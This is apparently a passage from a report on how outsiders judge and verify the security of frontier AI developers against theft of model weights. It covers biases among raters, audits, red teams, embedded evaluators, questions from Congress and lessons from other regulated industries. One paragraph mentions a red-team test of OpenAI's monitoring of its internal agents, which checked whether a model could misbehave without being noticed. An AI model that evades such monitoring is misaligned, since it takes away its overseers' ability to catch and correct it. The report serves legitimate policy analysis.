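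Low grades support the institute's argument that voluntary measures are failing, and its index also gives companies credit for positions the institute favours. One indicator covers how companies engage with proposed AI safety rules, and another covers whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. If graders weighted the ten indicators in that domain equally, those two would make up 2/60, or about 3.3 per cent, of the overall grade. That is more than twice the share for protection against theft, but getting an A rather than an F on both would raise a company's score by only 0.13.

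Any bias of this kind would probably lower every company's grade without changing their order much. The institute's ranking of the top companies also resembles the other rankings, so it deserves more trust than the institute's verdict that the entire industry is failing. The institute publishes the evidence behind its grades, so readers can check it.

Elon Musk supported the institute early on, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis, and the institute rates his company xAI. It gave xAI an F in 2026, which shows no sign of favouritism.

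SaferAI has a more direct connection to one of the companies it scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI contributed to the process of writing G42's framework. That framework came third of twelve with 24 per cent, ahead of Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's. SaferAI also derived its criteria from a risk management framework whose first author, Campos, founded SaferAI. Even if the scorers were fair, a company that took SaferAI's advice would be likely to do well on SaferAI's criteria. G42's rank is therefore weak evidence that its framework is better than its competitors'. The median score stays at 18 per cent if G42 is left out.

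The main scale for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, co-wrote the report, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page on Irregular's website. Irregular could benefit commercially from the scale, because it sells security testing and RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes tests by an elite outside team. But most security specialists would recommend such tests, and RAND's levels don't determine how much security a developer ought to buy. Almost half of the experts RAND interviewed had the opposite interest, since they were senior staff at frontier AI companies, which would have to pay for whatever the benchmarks required.

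Some of the people who estimate companies' actual security have worked for them. Jeffrey Ladish, for example, was on Anthropic's security team until 2022. Former employees may be biased by loyalty or resentment, but they also know things that aren't in any policy document. Ladish's inside knowledge was two years old when he guessed in his talk that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart's estimate the following year was close to his, so there is no obvious sign that his history biased his guess.

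### What the companies have answered

The companies have mostly responded in general terms. After the Winter 2025 edition of the index, OpenAI told The Independent that it tests its models thoroughly and works with outside experts on safeguards. It also said, in a statement quoted by The American Bazaar, that it shares its frameworks, evaluations and research to help raise industry standards. Google said its Frontier Safety Framework contains specific protocols for identifying and reducing severe risks before they appear. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated message.

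Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He has an interest in believing this, though five of nine companies did take part in 2026, after companies showed little or no interest at first.

Mistral, in its complaint about open models, and DeepMind, in its complaint about neglected work, both object to how raters choose what to count. In the quoted replies, no company disputes a particular mark or explains how it protects its weights. A company that thinks its security is underrated could publish the date of its last outside test and the kinds of attacker the testers imitated, which would be of almost no use to a thief.

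## What checks exist beyond public documents?

A team that tried to break into a developer's systems could settle disputes that public documents don't, such as whether xAI can keep out "a motivated non-state actor" or whether most developers belong between SL2 and SL3. Developers can pay for such tests, and governments have begun to ask for evidence and require audits. But the results mostly go to the company, a regulator or a member of Congress, so the public has little evidence to check outside assessments against.

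### Tests that developers pay for

A developer can hire an auditor, who checks its security controls against a list, or a red team, which attacks the company with its permission. Either could find things that don't appear in any policy, such as the old server where Calder, the invented developer, left a copy of its weights. The developer decides whether the work covers the weights, which attackers the testers imitate, and whether anyone else learns the result.

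Audits are also hard to compare. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft draw on standards ranging from SOC 2, the general audit standard that Cohere cited, to RAND's report on model weights. Two companies could therefore each pass an audit but have met different requirements. RAND's 262 controls for SL3 would give auditors a common list, though these controls are meant mainly to stop criminals and insiders.

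A red team that gets in provides stronger evidence about a company's security than one that fails. Zvi reports in *AI #192*, an issue of a weekly newsletter about AI, that red teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, the company's internal messaging system, through vulnerabilities in third-party products. That is good evidence that an outsider could have read some of Anthropic's internal discussions, but only weak evidence about the security of the model weights, which sit behind further defences. When a red team fails, the company may have been lucky. If a criminal gang had a 30 per cent chance of success at each attempt, three independent tests by an equally good team would all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34).

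Hired testers also can't imitate a state attacker. A good commercial team might match RAND's OC3 tier, but a realistic test at OC4 would need a government's help. The strictest of Mitch and colleagues' proposals for the AI industry includes government penetration tests, in which official teams try to break in. Until such tests take place, anyone who claims that a developer has reached SL4 or SL5 is relying mostly on the design of its security.

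Some commissioned work treats the developer's own models as a threat. METR red-teamed OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally, and Zvi summed up the outcome as "More work left to do." Such a test could show whether a model can misbehave unnoticed, but a human thief might not face the same defences.

### Audits and evaluators from outside

Illinois Senate Bill 315 requires independent audits from 2028. How much these audits reveal about the risk of theft will depend on the standard the auditors use. If they used each company's own framework, they could find that Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard without considering whether an engineer with access to the weights could steal them, because the standard excludes such employees. OpenAI's framework has no list of attackers for them to check. Auditors who applied RAND's levels instead could find fault with a company's framework as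 well as its practice.

The date is also late given when the companies themselves expect AI to automate AI research, so a company might build the model that most needs protecting before its first security audit.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could produce audits sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor would see evidence that the public doesn't, but the accord concerns AI safety in general, so the audit may not test the security of model weights, or may not test it against a particular attacker. The accord is voluntary, so a company that disliked an auditor's conclusions could leave.

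Amazon and Microsoft are not signatories, although both hold copies of Claude's weights in their data centres if the premise of Oliver Habryka's argument about Anthropic is right. An auditor who examined only Anthropic's own staff and offices would miss the people Habryka was worried about. To judge Anthropic's whole promise, the auditor would also need permission to inspect its cloud providers.

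Earlier that month, Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. OpenAI has since announced an arrangement that Zvi, in *AI #197*, describes as "at least some form of embedded evaluators". In *AI #195*, he had called them "somewhat embedded".

An evaluator embedded at a company for several months might notice things that an auditor on a short visit would miss, such as researchers routinely bypassing the approval system or someone keeping model weights on a laptop. But evaluators usually study what a model can do and how it behaves, and they may never look at the company's defences against thieves unless their agreement with the company covers them. The agreement also determines whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

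In August 2026 the European Commission asked developers for information about their security practices. The Commission can compare answers that companies would not give to a rater, such as how many people can access the model weights. The public learns the result only if the Commission or a company publishes it. The Commission would also have to check the written answers against companies' actual practices before it could confirm any estimate of a company's security level.

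### Questions from Congress

American legislators have asked the most direct questions about state attackers. In April 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks sent identical letters to nine companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), the senators asked whether the companies could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they detected espionage and managed insiders, and whether they had policies for notifying the government of threats. An honest answer to the first question would provide information that the companies' public frameworks lack. If the expert estimates are right, most companies would have to say that they could not stop a serious Chinese operation.

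Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes another question, about how many Chinese nationals each company employs and how many have direct or indirect privileged access to weights. The senators gave the companies until 20 May to reply. The number of people with access would help an assessor, but their nationality is a poor guide to risk. The engineer the FBI arrested over the recorder at OpenAI was Saudi, and a foreign service can hijack an American's account as easily as anyone else's.

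The day after the White House accord, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI). Alper reported for Reuters (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*) that Khanna requested data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and information about their defences. He warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity, and that theft by China could erase America's lead. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

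Answers to Khanna's request could help show how likely a theft is to become public, which is one of the least certain numbers in the debate. If the companies reported thefts they had kept quiet, the clean public record would lose most of its value as evidence. If they reported many failed attempts, an assessor could begin to estimate how often their defences work.

But companies can report only the attempts they notice. Suppose two developers each face twenty attempts in a year, and one detects eighteen because it has excellent monitoring, while the other detects two. The second would appear safer or less often targeted, although it may have lost its weights without knowing. To interpret the numbers, Khanna would also need to know how each company looks for intruders and how often its own red teams get past the monitoring.

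OpenAI's record gives some reason for concern about how quickly it would detect a theft. In a letter about the break-in at Hugging Face, published by Representative Casar's office, members of the House complained that OpenAI had failed to detect the incident for several days and had not released the relevant logs. The incident didn't involve theft of OpenAI's weights, and the company may watch its weights more closely than its test environments. But if a theft went unnoticed for three days, the thief could copy two terabytes at about 8 megabytes a second, which an ordinary office connection can carry, unless the company limited outgoing data.

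### How other industries check security

Mitch and colleagues looked for lessons in American industries that already have security rules. They studied regimes for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and several kinds of government contractor, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that a regime needs four elements:

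- leadership and institutional capacity, meaning a body with the legal authority, money and expertise to run it
- security requirements that tell companies what to protect and how well
- compliance verification, which establishes whether they have done it
- enforcement mechanisms, which make it costly to ignore the rules.

Where one of the elements was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more frequent.

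Health care is the clearest example of too little capacity. The rules for patient records cover more than a million organisations. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of investigators fell by 30 per cent, and at one point only 60 remained, or one for roughly every 17,000 organisations. The electricity industry's standards body instead lacked the power to penalise companies. For years it ran a voluntary scheme that some companies didn't fully follow, until Congress gave it that power in 2005.

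The White House accord resembles the electricity scheme before 2005. Trump has said he will name someone to oversee the accord, but an overseer without legal authority would depend on the companies' goodwill. In August 2026, Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the lack of permanent leadership at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation's (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). One advantage AI has over health care is its small number of companies. Sixty investigators would allow five for each of the twelve developers with published frameworks in METR's survey.

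The chemical industry's security rules set 18 objectives, such as deterring theft and controlling access, and let each plant propose how to meet them, after which officials reviewed the plans. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard similarly requires the company to stop specified attackers but leaves the means open. RAND's 262 SL3 controls are more prescriptive. Some of the people Mitch and colleagues interviewed found prescriptive rules easier to follow, while others thought they encouraged companies to tick boxes. Objectives leave a company more room to do too little, so an overseer has to judge whether its plan is good enough.

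Anthropic judges its own plan, and no official has approved the list of attackers it covers. Requirements also have to keep up with the threat. An independent review found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. Even a standard from 2024 may be out of date for developers of AI models that find new software flaws.

Relying on companies' answers about their own security is risky. In the early years of the health rules, officials mostly accepted organisations' self-assessments. When they began to audit a sample, they found widespread violations, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found contractors without multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. It now requires many contractors to undergo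 independent assessments.

Khanna, the senators and the Commission have all asked companies to describe themselves, the method that failed in both industries. Frontier developers may do better than those organisations, many of which were small and had little expertise. An independent audit is more reliable if the auditor is competent. In the payment card industry, some of the assessors' automated scanners missed known flaws, and companies with serious unfixed weaknesses received certificates.

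Nuclear operators face the strongest enforcement. They can't run a plant without a licence, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke. The Commission also posts violations and penalties on its website. Health officials publish breaches that affect more than 500 people on a page known as the "wall of shame". Regulators in most of the industries reserved severe penalties for serious or repeated violations and usually gave companies time to fix a problem. The chemical regime lost its enforcement powers when its legal authority expired in 2023.

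No American check on AI developers' security yet combines all four elements. A commissioned red team may verify a company's defences expertly but can't force the company to fix them. A legislator can embarrass a company but has no standard or team of inspectors. The Illinois audits come closest because a law requires them, but they will need capable auditors and a requirement that specifies which attackers the defences must withstand.

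Mitch and colleagues compare four ways to create stronger checks. Mandatory government standards, which they consider best able to defend against states, would improve security the most but also burden companies the most. A licence to sell to the federal government would cover only companies that want its business. An industry certificate would probably have weaker standards so that companies would join. Voluntary cooperation would burden developers the least and be the least effective.

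These ratings are judgements, because the researchers found too little public data on security performance to say which regimes produced the best results. Their case studies are fairly good evidence of what makes companies comply, but not of whether compliant companies can stop a thief, which would depend on how good the requirements were.

### Outside access as a way in

Every check that gives outsiders a closer look also gives thieves more people, accounts and documents to exploit. In February 2023, Meta shared its language model LLaMA with approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta lost control of it. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

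The three researchers, writing for the British defence institute RUSI, consulted 39 experts and rated the dangers of giving evaluators different kinds of access. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps substantially, and "low" that it contributes little. The table lists the four dangers closest to theft.

| What an evaluator can reach | Model theft | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the job |
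|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Weights and other internals, to read | High | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Weights and other internals, to change | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | High | Medium | Not rated |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | High | High |

Even someone who sees only a model's answers could use them for distillation. But the ratings don't justify denying access to all outsiders. Hurel and colleagues think that evaluators need deeper access for some tests, and that developers who refuse it out of caution make the tests worse. They call their ratings indicative, and Google supported the project. Google could benefit from a paper that stressed the dangers of access, though this one argues for making access safer.

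The table covers evaluators who study models, and a security auditor has different needs. She can find out whether a thief could read the weights without having to read them herself, but she must see how the company has set up its servers, so the last row is the closest match. Her report would also need protecting if it listed unfixed weaknesses.

Embedded evaluators add to the number of insiders. If Anthropic let them request access to systems that process weights, they would resemble the "sophisticated" insiders whom its ASL-3 standard excludes from its scope. How much risk they add depends largely on their security. Suppose 100 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of stealing them or being compromised by someone who does. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 9.5 per cent. Five equally safe evaluators would raise it to 10 per cent,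 but five who were each ten times as risky would raise it to about 14 per cent. Spies have reason to target evaluators, as hackers have already posed as AI insiders to get into policy experts' accounts.

Hurel and colleagues recommend ways to reduce the danger:

- Evaluators work with weights only inside a protected environment from which they can't export anything.
- They log in with hardware security keys, and their credentials expire automatically.
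- The developer records and reviews their sessions.
- The evaluators' organisation passes a security assessment before it gets access, and its staff undergo screening.

Most of these measures resemble what a careful developer would require of its own staff, so they should cost relatively little to extend. The developer could also avoid some of the danger of a red-team exercise by having the team try to steal a dummy file that is as large as the real weights and protected in the same way.

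Regulators create a separate problem that the RUSI paper doesn't cover. If the Commission or Khanna receives full answers, a single office will hold descriptions of several companies' defences, and a spy could steal them all at once. The theft of the American government's personnel records shows that this possibility isn't remote. An official can limit the damage by reading the most sensitive material at the company and taking away only the conclusions.
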